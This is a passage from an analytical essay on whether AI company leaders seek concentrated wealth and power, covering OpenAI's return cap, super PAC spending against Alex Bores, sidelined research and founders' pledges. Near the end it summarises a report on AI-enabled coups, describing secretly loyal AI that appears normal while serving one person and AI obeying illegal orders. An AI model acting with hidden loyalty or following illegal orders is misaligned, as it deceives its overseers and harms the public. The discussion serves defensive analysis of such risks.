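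OpenAI therefore gave up a safeguard, its cap on investors' returns, that was designed for almost exactly the future that people who fear an underclass describe. It likely did so because it needed a great deal of money to compete, and investors are more willing to fund a company that does not limit their returns. But OpenAI had designed the cap because it foresaw extreme profits, so its removal is good evidence that the company accepted a greater concentration of wealth in order to grow.

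### Spending against Alex Bores

In 2026, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety rules for large AI developers, and had published a plan to tax AI and pay the money directly to Americans. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), campaigned against him. Its donors include Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC spent roughly $8 million on the race, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* (2026). Bores lost by about four percentage points.

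An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) attributes the campaign to anger over the law Bores had written, so the campaign is weak evidence that the donors oppose sharing AI's profits. Bores warned that the ads would also deter other lawmakers. If the donors wanted that, they were buying influence over laws in general, not just over one seat in Congress.

Bores had rich supporters too. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent over $19 million on his behalf, according to a short summary in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Fortune (2026) reported that, nationally, groups favoring stricter safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, compared with $22 million by groups favoring looser ones. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and had more in reserve, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).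 Axios cautions against treating the result as a simple victory for the super PAC's money. Another group, backed by Bloomberg, had spent $10 million supporting the winner.

Both camps deliberately spent money to gain political power so that they could advance particular policies. But they spent that money against each other, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies share a single plan.

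The campaign against Bores also weakens the excuse that competition leaves companies no choice. The RAISE Act applies to every large developer, so reluctant competitors should welcome a rule like it. OpenAI earlier lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a safety bill that included outside audits and incident reports. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI's 2026 policy paper recommends much the same measures. He allows that the company may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules. An objection to state rules is plausible, since state laws are a clumsy way to regulate a national industry. It would be more convincing if OpenAI and Brockman were working as hard for a strong national law as they did against the state ones.

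### Research that OpenAI set aside

Sun also reports that OpenAI became less willing to study AI's harms after Chris Lehane, a veteran political lobbyist, joined in April 2024. Several of her sources said his team appeared to give low priority to studies that could produce unflattering results, including research on AI's environmental effects, differences in who uses ChatGPT, how it influences career decisions, and the economy's long-run future. An employee who worked with him said Lehane refused to publish research on a problem until the company had a solution. Lehane told Sun that he wanted the economists on his team to inform policy rather than do "niche" academic work.

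Both accounts could be true, because a manager who wants useful research can easily come to regard embarrassing findings as useless. Sun's sources are anonymous, and only the long-run forecasting bears directly on an underclass. If the sources are right, the episode suggests that OpenAI foresaw bad news about the economy and preferred not to publicize it. A company that accepts harm as a side effect would behave this way, but the behavior is not evidence that the company wants the harm, just as a tobacco company that hides research on cancer does not want its customers to get cancer.

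### Whether the warnings are sincere

The main evidence against a deliberate plan is that the people accused of it have warned about the danger in long essays and proposed taxes on themselves. People plotting to take power from the public would be unlikely to do this. Altman wrote in 2021 that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt. Amodei has warned about an underclass, enormous fortunes and the loss of democratic leverage.

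A common reply is that the warnings are advertising. An executive who says that AI will eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs is also telling employers that AI can do those jobs. Investors seem to like this message. When Block laid off nearly half its staff and its chief executive credited AI coding tools, its shares rose 25 percent in after-hours trading. Amodei denies that the warnings are advertising. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest".

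Two of Sun's findings support him. Her sources were gloomier in private, whereas people exaggerating for publicity would be gloomier on the record. And Lehane, the professional OpenAI hired to improve its message, talked about new jobs and economic growth, so he evidently did not think that predicting mass unemployment was good for business. By May 2026, according to Axios, the public had a lower opinion of AI than of the war in Iran, so frightening people further would probably not win customers. The warnings may still impress investors and corporate buyers, but they could be sincere even if they are profitable.

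A developer's sincere warning that AI could concentrate power is good evidence that power is not the developer's goal. But a developer who gives that warning cannot later claim that nobody saw the concentration coming, and by continuing the work has accepted the risk, unless stopping would make no difference.

Amodei's remark that power became concentrated "almost by accident" referred to the "randomness" of who ends up leading the companies. That part is believable, since nobody in 2015 could have known which laboratories would succeed. But the small number of winners was not an accident. OpenAI's leaders, with whom Amodei worked for several years before he left to found Anthropic, knew by 2017 that the leading laboratories would need billions of dollars.

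### Promises of money and a pause

Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they keep the promise, it will be strong evidence that getting rich is not their ultimate goal, but weaker evidence that they are not seeking power. A founder with $1 trillion who gave away 80 percent would still have $200 billion, and would have chosen which causes received the other $800 billion. If the $800 billion were taxed instead, elected governments would decide how to spend it. The pledge also does not require the founders to give up control of Anthropic.

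On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Delaying risks losing ground to competitors, so this suggests that Anthropic does not put its lead above everything else. The sacrifice may be small, though. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei's reasons also had nothing to do with jobs or the concentration of wealth. The delay mainly shows that a leading company can choose to slow down a little despite competition.

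### Whether AI had to develop this way

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the direction of technology is a choice. Engineers can build machines that replace people or that make people more productive and give them new tasks. Which kind they build depends on taxes, what investors will fund, and the beliefs of whoever has the power to set the agenda. Acemoglu and Johnson think the AI industry has focused on matching human intelligence when it should be trying to be useful to humans.

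Suppose a hospital can buy one of two AI systems at the same price. One replaces ten clerks and saves $600,000 a year. The other helps nurses care for more patients and brings in an extra $600,000 a year. The hospital has no financial reason to prefer either, but its workers have reason to prefer the second. When the choice is this close, a small tax or subsidy, or a strong union, could decide it. Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy as a precedent, since public pressure and government support helped make wind and solar power cheap.

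The argument that a society can choose which technologies to encourage works less well for general-purpose AI. A power loom and a sewing machine are separate inventions, but a model that can explain a contract to a lawyer can usually explain it to the lawyer's client as well. Developers can still decide which products to sell, though the same underlying model may be able to help a worker or replace her.

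The industry usually replies that rivals would build the same thing anyway. Altman gave this reason for starting a laboratory in 2015, and Mechanize's founders write that their only alternative is "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". This is mostly true for a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would probably reach the same capabilities within months.

The argument is partly circular for the industry as a whole. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they thought Google would build AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. Each new laboratory gave the others another reason to hurry. The expectation that only shareholders will be safe has a similar effect. Sun told 80,000 Hours that it helps explain why so much talent is flowing into a few laboratories. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry,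 warns that accepting the companies' path as "inevitable" would itself lead to a future that disenfranchises much of the public.

Governments can make rules for every company in their territory. Because so few firms make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines, a small group of countries could influence how fast AI develops almost everywhere. These countries would need to cooperate, which is difficult but possible. Competition therefore explains why a company that fears the result might build AI anyway, but not why it would resist rules that also applied to its competitors.

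### Seizing power with AI

Most of this evidence concerns people who gain power by building a successful business. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A coup requires someone to intend it, whereas people can gradually lose control over institutions without anyone intending that.

People who plot a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

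- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president even when an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** An executive or engineer could train an AI to serve him while it appeared to behave normally. If that AI helped to develop later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Governments and armies might then deploy systems that one person secretly controlled.
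- **Exclusive access.** The head of a leading company could use its best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone else had a comparable system.

The report shows how a coup could happen but does not show that anyone is planning one. A coup would not require an underclass, since a small group could seize power while most people still had jobs. Most people could also lose their economic value without anyone breaking the law. But a group that did seize power could decide what everyone else received.

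Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that do not depend on knowing what leaders want. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and make sure no single person can use the most powerful systems without oversight. These precautions make sense even if every current leader is sincere, because people can change their minds once they have power. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that they feared he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary".

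A formal right to remove a leader may not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board used that right to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and this got him reinstated within days. Employees could use the same economic leverage to stop a chief executive who was trying to seize power, but they would lose it if AI did all the company's work.
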